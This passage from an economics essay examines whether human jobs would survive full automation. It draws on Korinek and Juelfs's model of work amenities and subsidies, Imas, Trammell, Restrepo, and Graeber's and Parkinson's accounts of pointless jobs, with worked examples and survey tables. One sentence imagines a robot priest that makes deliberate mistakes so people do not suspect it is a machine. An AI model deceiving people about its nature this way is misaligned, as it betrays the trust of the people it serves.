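Under this ordering, the least productive people end up happiest, since they consume as much as everyone else and have more free time. Charoenwong finds this "a little strange" and doubts that adding up welfare is the right standard. A reader who agrees with him because productive people deserve more has to defend a good deal of inequality. In the United States, people near the top of the distribution consume about four times as much as people near the bottom. On a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value, a planner would choose that gap only by counting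 the richer group's welfare sixteen times as heavily. The more serious limitation is practical, because this planner knows everyone's productivity and can get the ablest people to work without paying them more, which no government can do. Korinek and Juelfs offer the result as a benchmark.

If jobs also differ in how much people like them, the planner ends the disliked ones first. Real automation may not follow that order. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares job satisfaction and meaning with estimates of which occupations machines could take over. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying ones. In the 2023 estimates, that pattern weakens or even reverses, because AI can now do some of the tasks of teachers, therapists and senior executives. Both sets of estimates cover what machines might do, not jobs lost.

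### Work for its own sake

In economics, an amenity is anything about a job other than pay that makes the worker better off. Korinek and Juelfs write the amount a person gets as *a* = *αℓ*, where *ℓ* is time at work and *α* is the amenity each unit of that time provides. They add the value of this amount, *x*(*a*), to welfare. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Jacobs's formula, which measured the value of money.) A person who hates the job has a negative *α*.

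Amenities lower the productivity at which work is worthwhile. Take *x* = ln(1 + *αℓ*) and consumption of 10 above subsistence. The threshold is then 10 × (1 − *α*), so a job with *α* = 0.5 is worth doing at a productivity of 5, where a job without amenities needs 10. When *α* reaches 1 the threshold is zero. In general it reaches zero at

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{v'(1)}{x'(0)}$$

which compares the cost of the first moment of work with the pleasure of the first bit of amenity. Anyone whose *α* exceeds this value should keep working even at *w* = 0, however rich society becomes. With *α* = 2 the threshold is −10, so the job would be worth doing even if it used up materials. Most people would call that a hobby.

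With *w* = 0 and *α* = 2, the best amount of such work is *ℓ* = 1/4, where the marginal loss from reduced leisure, 1/(1 − *ℓ*), equals the marginal gain in amenity, 2/(1 + 2*ℓ*). If *ℓ* = 1 means all 112 waking hours of a week, that is 28 hours. The person gains as much from this useless job as from a 12.5% rise in consumption above subsistence. With these functions, the best share of time to spend working stays below one half, however much the person enjoys the job.

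Korinek and Juelfs also give a way to identify who is above the threshold. They define a compensating differential *z*, the extra income that would leave a person exactly as well off without the job as with it. Anyone whose *z* is more than the job pays must get more from the work itself than they lose in leisure, so they should keep working at *w* = 0.

They suspect that most people are on the other side, and cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide are not engaged at work. That is loose evidence, since a bored employee may still value the routine. It also seems at odds with Jacobs, who found that 81% of workers were satisfied with their jobs. Jacobs also asked workers what income they would leave their jobs for, which comes much closer to measuring *z*. Roughly a quarter said they would need more than their full salary. In the model, those people should keep their jobs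 even if the jobs produced nothing.

### When to pay people for useless work

So far, nobody needs a wage to do the useless job. A permit-checker who gets enough out of the work will do it unpaid, and one who stays at home has decided it isn't worth the time. The town has a reason to pay only if staying at home is a bad decision, and Korinek and Juelfs allow for two ways it could be.

One is an externality, an effect on other people that no price reflects. The permit-checker may be good company for colleagues, or a population with jobs may be politically calmer. Externalities can also be harmful. People who work hard for status lower other people's standing, and the town's full morning buses slow everyone down.

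The other is an internality, an effect on the permit-checker that they fail to take into account. Korinek and Juelfs describe a man who spends his days lonely but would be happier in a job with regular hours and company. They also describe the opposite case, a hard worker who believes work makes him happy but would be happier at home with his family.

They combine the two in a formula for the best subsidy *s*, paid per unit of time worked:

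$$s = \frac{\bar{\alpha}\,\bar{x}'(\bar{a}) + \left[\alpha x'(a) - \hat{\alpha} x'(\hat{a})\right]}{u'(c)}$$

The first term in the numerator is the externality. Here *ᾱ* is how much this person's work adds to an amenity *ā* that everyone shares, such as social peace, and *x̄*′ is the value of a little more of that amenity. The term in brackets is the internality. In it, *α* is what the person actually gets from work, *α̂* is what the person believes they get, and *a* and *â* are the corresponding amounts of amenity. Dividing by *u*′(*c*), the value of an extra unit of consumption, expresses the total in units of goods. If the numerator is negative, the best policy is a tax on work.

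Suppose there are no externalities and the earlier person with *w* = 0 and a true *α* of 2 believes that *α* is only 0.5. That is below the threshold of 1, so the person stays at home and misses the benefit of those 28 hours. At *ℓ* = 1/4 the true marginal amenity is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and the perceived one is 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44, a difference of about 0.89. With consumption of 10 above subsistence, an extra unit is worth 1/10, so the subsidy that corrects the mistake is about 8.9 units of consumption per unit of time. A quarter of a unit of time earns about 2.2. To keep total consumption at 10, the town would pay 7.8 unconditionally and the other 2.2 only for attendance.

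If society becomes richer and consumption above subsistence rises to 100, the subsidy has to rise to about 89, because extra goods now matter a tenth as much. With logarithmic utility the town can still manage this, since the conditional part stays at 22% of consumption above subsistence. But logarithms assume fairly mild curvature, and when Korinek and Juelfs discuss inequality they use a function with more, in which people ten times richer value an extra unit a hundredth as much. The subsidy would then have to rise from 8.9 to about 890. If the person received 100 unconditionally, no bonus would get them to work a quarter of the time. A bonus can do that only if the unconditional income is at most about 11 above subsistence. A town that could afford to give everyone 100 would therefore have to withhold most of it from people who stay at home, to make them work for their own good.

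### What Korinek and Juelfs recommend

Some writers on automation want to give an income only to people who contribute something, for instance through public works. Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income that starts small and grows automatically as machines' share of national income rises. Recipients who like working could keep doing it for its own sake. An unconditional income also lets workers turn down bad jobs, so employers have to offer better pay or pleasanter work.

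Korinek and Juelfs mention that a government that wanted to keep people in jobs could require private companies to hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit, or pay a penalty. These companies would have a reason to make the jobs enjoyable, since people accept less pay for work they like.

They concede to the voters that during the transition, while people brought up to value hard work are still adjusting, it may be desirable for the state to support jobs for those who want them. In the long run they expect society to find better ways of providing company, structure and political calm. This is a conjecture that the model does not establish, and they base it partly on the contentment of retired people. They hope that whole societies could come to feel, as pensioners do, that they have earned a rest.

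Not all economists accept this. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of "Public finance in the Age of AI"*, responds to a later paper in which Korinek and Lee Lockwood again recommend a basic income. His intuition is that a large basic income would do little to help societies through the change. He suggests large negative tax rates, in effect wage subsidies, for work that pays little today but means a lot to the people who do it. In the model, only an externality or an internality would justify these subsidies, because people who already find the work meaningful would do it on a basic income. Weinzierl does not say which he has in mind. In slides for a 2023 talk, Korinek and Juelfs warn that proposals to preserve work often leave out their rationale and may partly reflect "status quo" bias.

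### Does *α* survive when nobody needs the work?

The model treats *α* as a fixed number, so a nurse who gets a great deal out of nursing would get just as much out of it if machines had already treated all the patients. The claim about Jacobs's workers relies on the same assumption, since their answers were about jobs that somebody presumably needed done.

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) drops this assumption. Its workers value producing something useful and also value the difference that their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task takes away the second value even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose the town scrapped the software that checks permits, so that a person had to check them. The permit-checker would be useful again, but would still know that the town could have managed without a permit-checker. Consistent with this, Jacobs finds that workers who thought AI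 likely to automate their jobs would accept less money to leave, and that the effect was stronger among those who cared most about purpose or companionship. But people who expect to lose a job anyway have another reason to accept an early offer.

An economist's post from August 2026, *What if people value their work mattering?*, treats the worker's marginal product, meaning what an extra hour of work adds to output, as part of welfare in its own right. A subsidy cannot restore the welfare lost when work stops mattering, because it raises pay without making the work matter more. If people also value wealth less when their work does not matter, even enormous wealth may not compensate them. One reader asked whether the economist would want to ban AI from a field it had already taken over, so that people would be needed there again. The economist thought this hard to justify for a single field,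 but reasonable in a world with no interesting problems left for people.

Suppose that, in the worked example, 1.2 of the permit-checker's *α* of 2 comes from believing that someone needs the result. In a job that nobody needs, *α* is then 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the best choice is to stay at home. If the town still believes that *α* is 2 and pays the subsidy of 8.9, the permit-checker will work 28 hours a week as before, because the decision depends only on the perceived 0.5 and the pay. But the permit-checker's loss is now equivalent to a 10% cut in consumption above subsistence, where before there was a 12.5% gain. The result therefore depends on how much of a job's value comes from its being useful. *What is Meaningful Work?* (De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti, 2025) finds that social impact is the most effective route to meaning among American workers, which suggests that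 the share is large.

### Measuring people's mistakes

Korinek and Juelfs admit that they do not know how to measure the externalities and internalities, and that people disagree about what benefits work brings. They add that letting some people impose their view on the rest conflicts with liberal principles. Internalities are especially hard to measure, because doing so means showing that people are wrong about what is good for them.

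Akay, Bargain and Jara (2015), in *Back to Bentham*, followed 1,881 single British adults between 1996 and 2005. They made two estimates of how people trade income against free time, one from the hours people chose to work and one from how satisfied they said they were with their lives. On average the two estimates agreed closely, as if people chose the hours that made them most satisfied, but for some groups they diverged. *Optimal taxation when people do not maximize well-being* (2016), which also uses British life-satisfaction data, finds that people on low incomes tend to work too little for their own good and people on high incomes too much. Both results can be true, because mistakes in opposite directions may cancel out in an average.

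The second result seems to support the town's voters, at least where poorer residents are concerned, but it comes from people who had ordinary jobs, or could have looked for one, in a society that expects healthy adults to work. Some of their satisfaction from working was probably relief at meeting that expectation, as the improvement among unemployed people at pension age suggests. An estimate of the internality that includes this relief would be too high for a society in which few people have jobs. Akay and colleagues also left out anyone who was looking for work and could not find it, the group for whom governments usually invent jobs.

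The benefits of volunteering seem to grow little after two hours a week. In the worked example, the benefits of work keep growing for much longer, which is why the best answer was 28 hours. If they level off as early as they do for volunteers, even a planner who was sure of the internality would want the permit-checker to work only one morning a week.

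## Hiring people because people are scarce

So far the case for the permit-checker's job has rested on how it benefits the permit-checker, but jobs could also exist because customers prefer human workers. Factories in a fully automated society can make more of everything except people, so if enough customers want a human being to cook their dinner or teach their children, people will keep their jobs without any subsidy.

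### A machine that makes anything

Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, take this idea to its limit by imagining a machine that produces any good or service at no cost. At first only some people own one. The most popular goods become free, and everything else becomes relatively expensive, because wages tend to rise across the economy even where productivity doesn't. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and see it today in nursing, teaching and the arts. Once everybody has a machine, all prices fall to zero, and companies have no reason to sell things that people can make at home for free.

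Alfano and Maffettone think jobs would survive even then because people care about status, by which they mean an informal ranking based on comparison with others. Nobody can buy status directly. Other people confer it in response to what they see, so people compete for it through visible purchases. Status is also positional, meaning that one person can rise only if someone else falls. Like Keynes's relative needs, the wish for it therefore survives any amount of growth. Growth even intensifies the competition, since it makes ordinary goods cheap without adding to the goods in fixed supply, such as paintings by Van Gogh.

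Alfano and Maffettone use the example of a Prada trainer that sells for €870 and is no better than much cheaper shoes, except that it displays the logo. Once anyone's machine can make a perfect copy, wearing the trainer no longer sets anyone apart. Alfano and Maffettone think buyers who want to stand out will then turn to human time, which the machine cannot multiply. A coat that took a tailor a month would carry more status than an identical coat from the machine. The tailor would sew it to be able to buy other people's time. People would still need money, since a tailor who wants to hear a singer cannot count on finding one who needs a coat.

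Alfano and Maffettone accept that the argument fails if the machine can copy human beings. Their own account of status also creates a problem for it. Suppose everyone in the town works ten hours a week and spends the pay on ten hours of other people's time, purely for show. If they all go up to twenty hours, their ranking stays the same and everyone loses ten hours of leisure. Korinek and Juelfs would count that as a harmful externality and a reason to tax the work. Alfano and Maffettone reply that competing through purchases is better than fighting. That is true, but the townspeople could also do neither and keep their leisure.

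The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because human time is still scarce, people who want status will buy it. They could instead buy a Van Gogh, which would also be scarce but keeps hardly anybody in work, or a machine-made product that its seller keeps scarce by refusing to make more.

### Scarcity on purpose

Luxury companies already limit supply on purpose. Ferrari's head in Australasia told CarsGuide that the strategy would always be "building one less car than the market wants". He also said the factory could not make many more than 15,000 cars a year, so some of the shortage was real. But Ferrari's 2021 annual report, quoted in the forum post *Analyzing Ferrari's 2021 Annual Report*, warned that raising production too far might "erode the desirability" of its cars. According to Vozpópuli, Ferrari shipped 13,640 cars in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before, and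 its revenue rose 7% to €7.1 billion.

Shoppers sued the French fashion house Hermès in California, alleging that it offers its Birkin handbag only to people who have already spent heavily on its other products. The court dismissed the case because scarcity and selective selling are not illegal in themselves, and the shoppers had not shown any harm to competition (Kully and Lada, 2025, *Hèrmes Bags Antitrust Win That Clarifies Luxury Tying Claims*). They appealed, and in May 2026 Hermès asked the appeal court to uphold the dismissal (Eslinger, 2026, *Hermès Urges 9th Circ. To Back Toss Of Birkin Antitrust Case*).

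These companies show that a business can maintain a shortage for years, and that customers will pay for it even when they know it is deliberate. But the shortage protects prices and prestige, not jobs. Ferrari has a little over 5,000 employees at its headquarters in Maranello, and Ara reports that the company could sell every car it was able to build. If it built more, it would presumably need more people. Ferrari could also keep to the same limit of 13,640 cars with a factory run by robots.

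This is a difficulty for Alfano and Maffettone. In the world they imagine, anyone can copy a Ferrari, but a copy would not appear in the company's register, so people who want status might compete for the registered cars. For jobs to survive, buyers have to care that a person made the thing, not just that few people have it.

### What buyers pay for

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026) that buyers often do care whether a person is involved in what they buy. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of a product's value. It includes artists, tailors, teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff. As machines make other things cheap, Imas expects spending and jobs to move there, much as they moved out of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under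 2% now. By one estimate in the essay, more than three quarters of such shifts happen because people want different things as they get richer, and the rest because relative prices change. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

Imas also found in an experiment that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would not be able to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. They seem to have liked having something that others lacked. The result supports the idea that wants are comparative and hard to satisfy, but this kind of scarcity doesn't create jobs, because excluding people made the product more valuable without anyone doing more work.

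In a second experiment, which is closer to the question of jobs, people bid for art prints that were either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human and 21% to the value of one made with AI. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference for the AI prints, which does not match the essay. In both accounts, buyers paid more for rarity when a person had made the print.

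Art is the most favourable case, though, because people often buy it for its connection with the artist. Far less is known about haircuts or legal advice. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, and that someone would have to ask customers how much more they would pay for a person to do each one.

### Three conditions

Korinek and Juelfs set out what would have to be true for nostalgic jobs to last once machines can do everything.

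Buyers must be able to tell a human from a machine. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than any human priest and makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody suspects it is a robot. Sellers have a clear reason to disguise machine work as human work. Alfano and Maffettone note that the shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt will embroider initials on shirts that are not handmade to make them look handmade. They cite this as evidence that customers prize handwork, but it is also evidence that some customers are happy with a cheaper imitation. Buyers can tell more easily with a masseur than with someone who writes letters or songs.

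Buyers must also keep preferring people when machines do the job better. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that they always should. Artificial judges might be fairer than human ones, and if self-driving cars killed far fewer people, insisting on human drivers would seem "brutish". Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch. In reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point to sport, where audiences come to see human struggle and achievement. The preference for people is probably most durable where the performance itself is the product, as in sport, and least durable where a worse result could hurt someone.

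Finally, people need enough income to pay one another. In Alfano and Maffettone's world this is easy, because everyone owns a machine and only has to pay for other people's time. If a few people own the machines, everyone else's wages depend on how much those few spend on human company and craft. Patel adds that the barista spends some of their wages on machine-made goods, and the machines don't spend that money on other people's work. Unless owners keep spending on people, or a government shares out the income, trade between people will shrink. If only a few nostalgic jobs remain, they may pay no better than pressing the "on" switch in Korinek and Juelfs's example.

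When all three conditions hold, the jobs are not artificial work, because customers really want a human. How to classify a law that reserves judgeships for humans depends on its motive, as it did with New Jersey's petrol rule. The law meets a real demand if citizens want humans to judge them, but it is simulated scarcity if legislators only want to keep lawyers in work.

### Would spending move to people?

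Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, contains both the best argument for Imas's view and the best argument against it. Both can be put in one formula for the value a consumer gets:

$$u = N\left(1 - e^{-K/N}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-L}\right)$$

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, and *L* is the quantity of goods that must by their nature come from a human, such as concerts. However large these quantities are, machine-made goods can never be worth more than *N* in total, and human-made goods can never be worth more than 1. In a competitive market, the price of each kind of good follows the value of its last unit.

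Setting *N* to 10 makes people care far more about machine-made goods. With *L* still at 1, they spend about 9% of their money on human-made goods when *K* is 10, and about 99% when *K* is 100, because another machine-made thing is then worth almost nothing to them. So a mild taste for human work is enough to make it dominate spending, as long as machines only produce more of the same.

But they may also produce new things. If *K* is 100 and new inventions have raised *N* to 100 too, the human share of spending falls to about 1%. Trammell thinks this is more likely, because it is what has happened so far. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones, and they spend next to nothing on singers. Arts, entertainment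 and recreation together make up 1.1% of the American economy, slightly less than mining. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers, yet societies hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages still spend a share close to zero.

Imas answers that factory shirts displaced hand-woven ones when most households were poor, and that people will return to buying human work once the basics cost almost nothing. Imas also grants that labour's share of all income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial.

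A fall in labour's share of income does not in itself threaten jobs. Labour now receives about 60% of income. If the economy grew a hundredfold and labour's share fell to 1%, total pay would still be two thirds higher than today. Trammell's point about time is more worrying. A concert takes up an evening, and as other ways to spend the evening improve, people may turn the concert down even if it is free. Few people would choose a slow, bumpy horse over a car just because the horse was free. If customers lose interest in human services in the same way, the price of those services could fall to zero, however rich the customers are.

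### When the machine costs more than the person

Restrepo gives a reason jobs could survive even if buyers don't care who does the work. The argument starts from artificial general intelligence, which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do any valuable work with a finite amount of computing. Computing power keeps growing but is limited at any moment, so using it for one task leaves less for others.

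Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as food and energy production, science and defence, is essential for growth. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality, crafts, design and the courts, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with an ever-growing need. They may never take over some supplementary work, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

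Suppose that replacing an hour of a barista's work takes ten units of computing, and each unit could produce $3 worth of goods elsewhere. Replacing the barista then costs $30 an hour, so a café that can hire one for $20 should do so even if its customers don't care who makes the coffee. But no café will pay more than $30, however rich the country becomes. Because wages are capped while the economy keeps growing, Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income goes to zero. Even at the top of the usual estimates, all eight billion human brains together perform fewer than 10²⁸ operations a second, while the world's computers might one day reach 10⁵⁴.

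Korinek and Juelfs also put a ceiling on wages, but in their example the ceiling halves every two years until it is below the cost of staying alive. In Restrepo's model it levels off, because there is always more bottleneck work for an extra unit of computing to do. Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot earn less than before, since some of them could always set up a zone without the technology and produce what they used to. This holds only if people and machines do not compete for anything else that is scarce. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and would have to outbid the data centres for them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers will gain. They add that the owners of the machines may have the political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

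These jobs are not artificial, because a machine would cost more than the person, including the value of what it could have been doing instead. A government could deliberately keep people in work the same way by limiting the supply of computing, which would be simulated scarcity on a large scale. In Restrepo's model this would be a mistake, because more computing never lowers total wages, though it can lower the wages of particular workers.

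This may not comfort the barista if they work because it matters to others, since the job would be real but would barely matter. Restrepo observes that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, whereas in the automated economy "we would not be missed".

### How many people, and on what terms?

Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, by Imas's count, or roughly three in ten workers. That is an upper estimate of today's relational work, because much of their work is not relational. Patients may want a doctor to sit with them and explain their results, but not to fill in the insurance forms. If machines take over the forms, each doctor can sit with more patients, and the number of doctors will fall unless patients want much more time with them.

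Customers' time also limits how much of this work there can be. For personal services to give everyone Keynes's fifteen-hour week, people would have to spend an average of fifteen hours a week being nursed, taught, massaged or waited on one to one. The limit is looser for handmade goods, because the customer need not be there while the tailor sews, but tighter for performances, because one singer can entertain a thousand people at once. Relational work could probably occupy many people for part of the week, but it seems unlikely to fill the town's offices from nine to five.

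Alfano and Maffettone are optimistic about the terms of such work. They argue that a free machine in every home would work like a generous basic income, so workers could refuse dull or dangerous jobs. They also think people can find purpose in serving other people's wish for rank, because most work in rich countries already serves wants and not needs. But if the machine supplies everything else, only people who want other people's time have a reason to earn. The permit-checker, who wanted a routine and some company, may have nothing that rank-seekers want to buy. Alfano and Maffettone accept that some people's time would be worth much more than others', and Collier expects relational jobs to go to people with the right connections.

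If a few people own the machines, the terms of being hired for being human are worse. A nurse whose patient wants company does something useful, but a footman whose employer wants to outrank a neighbour mainly serves to show how much the employer can spend. A household with twelve footmen therefore outranks one with ten, even if the extra two only stand in the hall. The footman's job is not artificial by the definition used here, because the employer does want a human. But it shares the main drawback of artificial jobs, that the work itself achieves nothing, and it also makes the footman dependent on one employer's vanity.

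Rich people may also satisfy that vanity in other ways. They already compete by owning things that produce something, such as sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies, and some compete over who is wealthiest. Trammell expects wealth to pass increasingly to such people, because they reinvest what others spend on footmen. In principle, two of them trying to outdo each other would be enough to push labour's share of income towards zero.

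## How pointless jobs arise without anyone planning them

David Graeber believed that modern companies and public bodies hire retainers, as a household does when it takes on a twelfth footman for show, but without anyone planning it. He thought that pointless jobs had filled the hours Keynes expected people to have free. In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (2013), he suspected that many office workers already do only about fifteen useful hours a week and spend the rest of their forty or fifty on motivational seminars, Facebook and downloading television series.

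Graeber cited a report on American employment between 1910 and 2000, in which professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers grew from a quarter to three quarters of the total while farm, factory and domestic work shrank. The growing group includes nurses and teachers, whom he thought indispensable. The figures show which kinds of work people moved into when machines took over the old jobs, but not whether the new jobs were worth doing.

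### Graeber's theory

Graeber expanded the essay into a book, *Bullshit Jobs*, in 2018. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022), which tests his theory, quotes his definition of a bullshit job as paid employment so "completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the person doing it cannot justify it, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. Graeber left the judgement to the worker because he thought nobody could measure social value objectively, but he also believed that workers usually judge correctly. Because the definition includes "pernicious" jobs, a telemarketer who is very good at selling people things they don't need may have a bullshit job.

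Graeber sorted these jobs into five types, according to Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?* Flunkies, such as lift operators, make somebody else feel important. Goons, such as lobbyists, deceive people on an employer's behalf. Duct tapers, such as some customer service staff, provide stopgaps for problems that somebody ought to fix properly. Box tickers produce documents that let an organisation appear to be doing something. One told Graeber that he had charged a drug company about £12,000 for a two-page report, which the company never used because its meeting didn't reach that agenda item. Taskmasters are managers who give others useless tasks.

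He attributed the growth of such jobs to what he called "managerial feudalism". He argued that since the 1970s the rich have made more of their money by appropriating wealth through finance than by producing things, so they have less reason to invest in production and more reason to spend on an entourage that maintains their power and prestige. Members of the entourage acquire subordinates of their own for the same reason. Automation, he argued, frees people to fill these posts, and student debt makes graduates willing to take them.

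The 2013 essay also gives a moral reason, which is that people believe work is good in itself and that anyone who avoids it deserves nothing. The political reason is that this belief suits the ruling class, which regards a happy population with free time as a "mortal danger". Graeber did not think anybody had designed the system, and attributed it to almost a century of trial and error. The political reason is the weakest part of the theory, because a manager's wish for standing, rather than a general fear of idle crowds, explains why that manager hires a particular assistant.

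Graeber thought pointless jobs did workers a deeper harm than boredom. He believed people need to see themselves as able to affect the world, and that a pointless job takes this away while forcing them to pretend it hasn't. He drew on the psychologist Karl Groos, who argued that people play to exercise their powers as an end in itself. Ethics at Work's *Punching the Clock* gives Graeber's conclusion that if make-believe play expresses freedom, make-believe work imposed by others represents a total lack of it.

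### How organisations create work for themselves

A commenter on Graeber's essay objected that private firms hire people because it makes them money. Public offices do not have to make money, and the best-known account of how they accumulate staff is a satirical article that the historian C. Northcote Parkinson published in *The Economist* in 1955. It begins with the remark that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". Parkinson derived the growth of an office from two assumptions, that officials want to multiply subordinates but not rivals and that they make work for one another.

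In Parkinson's example, an official, A, feels overworked. A could share the work with a colleague, B, but B would then be a rival for promotion. A therefore asks for two subordinates, C and D, because a single subordinate would know the whole job and might take it over. When C complains of overwork, A lets C have two assistants and gives D two as well to keep the peace. Seven people now do what A used to do alone, and all of them are busy drafting, amending and forwarding one another's papers. One letter passes around the office until A, working late, rewrites the reply into what A would have sent in the first place.

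Parkinson used the British navy as evidence. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20 and the number of sailors and officers from 146,000 to 100,000, while the number of officials at the Admiralty, the navy's head office, rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The number of officials for each large ship rose from 32 to 178. He found similar growth at the Colonial Office, whose staff increased from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954 as Britain was losing its colonies. He concluded that staff would grow by 5 to 7% a year whether their work increased, shrank or disappeared.

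These examples do not establish a law. Parkinson picked two offices that suited his argument, and a navy with aircraft, submarines and wireless may need more administration per ship than one without them. But his reasoning requires only that officials gain from having subordinates and do not pay for them, which is also true of managers in a large company. Hanania makes a modern version of the argument when he suggests that managers like having people to boss around.

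Competition between firms can also create unneeded work, even when every job makes money for the employer. Suppose two soft-drink companies share a market that yields 100 in profit. An advertising department costs 10, and if only one company has one, that company takes 70 of the 100.

| | Rival does not advertise | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not advertise | 50 | 30 |
| Company advertises | 60 | 40 |

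The numbers are the company's profit. Whatever its rival does, the company earns 10 more by advertising, so both companies advertise and each ends up with 40 instead of 50. Neither can safely close its advertising department alone, although both would gain if they did so together. Real advertising also informs some customers and may increase total sales, so the two companies' efforts do not cancel out entirely. The same incentives apply to litigation and lobbying, and Graeber applied the argument to armies, which countries need mainly because other countries have them.

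Rules that require proof of good conduct also create work. Someone adopts a rule for a sensible reason, such as checking how a school spends public money, and most of the burden falls on the people who fill in the forms. An official who abolishes a form risks blame if something later goes wrong and gets little credit if nothing does, so forms accumulate. A council officer in Britain told Graeber that he spent most of his time "feeding the beast" with meaningless numbers for senior managers. In a comment under Graeber's essay, a teacher described having to produce much more data than before to get the same funding. The town's permit-checker might have a job because of such a rule, written before the software existed and never repealed.

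Trade unions have sometimes kept posts going after the work had disappeared. Contracts with the printers' union required many American newspapers to pay their own compositors to reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print, and the print shop then melted down the new type unused. The printers called this work "bogus", and in 1953 the US Supreme Court held that the practice was lawful because the compositors actually did the work. Railway unions similarly kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend. These jobs are closer to make-work than Parkinson's are, because the unions wanted the posts. But the unions were defending their members' existing jobs, and nobody would have invented these jobs from scratch.

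Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, looked for several such causes in surveys of workers from dozens of countries. They found no clear link between the share of workers who thought their jobs useless and strict laws against dismissal, which might force firms to keep people with nothing to do. That share was slightly higher when the economy was weak, as it would be if firms kept idle staff until business recovered. Both results are weak evidence because they relied on earlier survey years, and Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Corrigendum*, report that they miscoded the answers from two of those years.

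### What workers say about their own jobs

Graeber's main evidence for how many jobs are pointless was a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job was not making a meaningful contribution to the world. A Dutch survey found 40%. Graeber argued that 37% of the remaining jobs exist to support the pointless ones, such as cleaning a lobbying firm's offices, which would bring the total to about 60%. Soffia and colleagues point out that this breaks his own rule that workers know best whether their jobs are pointless, since these cleaners had presumably told YouGov that their jobs were worthwhile.

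Others have since surveyed more people or asked different questions. They include Soffia and colleagues, Dur and van Lent, and the sociologist Simon Walo, whose 2023 study the University of Zurich describes in *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. Zhou, Davies and colleagues report a recent British survey in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, and YouGov (2024) has repeated its original poll.

| Source | Workers | What they judged | Unfavourable answers |
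|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Britain, 2015 | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% no, 13% unsure |
| YouGov | 5,889 in Britain, 2024 | The same | 33% no |
| University of Zurich (Walo's study) | 1,811 in the US, 2015 | Whether they feel they have a positive impact on community and society, and do useful work | 19% never or rarely |
| Dur and van Lent | Over 27,000 in 37 countries, 2015 | "My job is useful to society" | 8% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed |
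| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries, 2015 | Whether they have the feeling of doing useful work | 4.8% rarely or never |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,465 in the UK, 2023–24 | The same | 5% rarely or never |

Most of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. In Britain in the same year, 37% told YouGov that they made no meaningful contribution to the world, but only 10% disagreed that their job was useful to society. Someone who repairs photocopiers can easily think the job useful without thinking that it contributes to the world. In the survey that Soffia and colleagues used, 9% of British workers doubted the importance of their work, and 5.6% of workers in Britain and Ireland together rarely or never felt that they did useful work. When YouGov later asked British workers whether their job was meaningful, 26% said it was not, and only 9% chose "not meaningful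 at all".

The results also depend on how researchers count the answers. YouGov offered yes, no and don't know, whereas Soffia and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted anyone who "sometimes" felt useful as having a useful job. They defend their question by arguing that Graeber required a job only to supply something people want, not to improve the world. That is a fair reading of "pointless" but a poor test for "pernicious". A lobbyist may feel very useful to a client while thinking the country would be better off without lobbyists, and the question about society would be more likely to identify that person. The best estimate for the share of jobs that fit Graeber's description is therefore probably between 5% and 10%. Walo's 19% reflects a higher standard, since a job can be worth doing even if the worker doesn't regularly feel that it has a social impact.

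None of these surveys measures artificial work directly, since people can wrongly think their own jobs useful or pointless. Parkinson's seven officials were all busy and might have said they felt useful, though one person could have done the work. Dur and van Lent acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how much labour is wasted. Graeber overestimated how many people think their own jobs pointless, but nobody knows how many jobs are unneeded.

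### Which of Graeber's predictions held

Surveys since 1989 give no sign that pointless jobs are increasing, although Graeber expected them to be increasing rapidly. Among EU employees, the share who rarely or never felt useful fell from 7.2% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. In Dur and van Lent's corrected figures, the share who thought their job useless to society was 12% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 2005, and 8% in 2015, though the countries in the sample changed. YouGov's figure fell by four points in nine years. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, over 80% of EU workers considered their work useful. There could still have been a rise before 1989, which these surveys would have missed.

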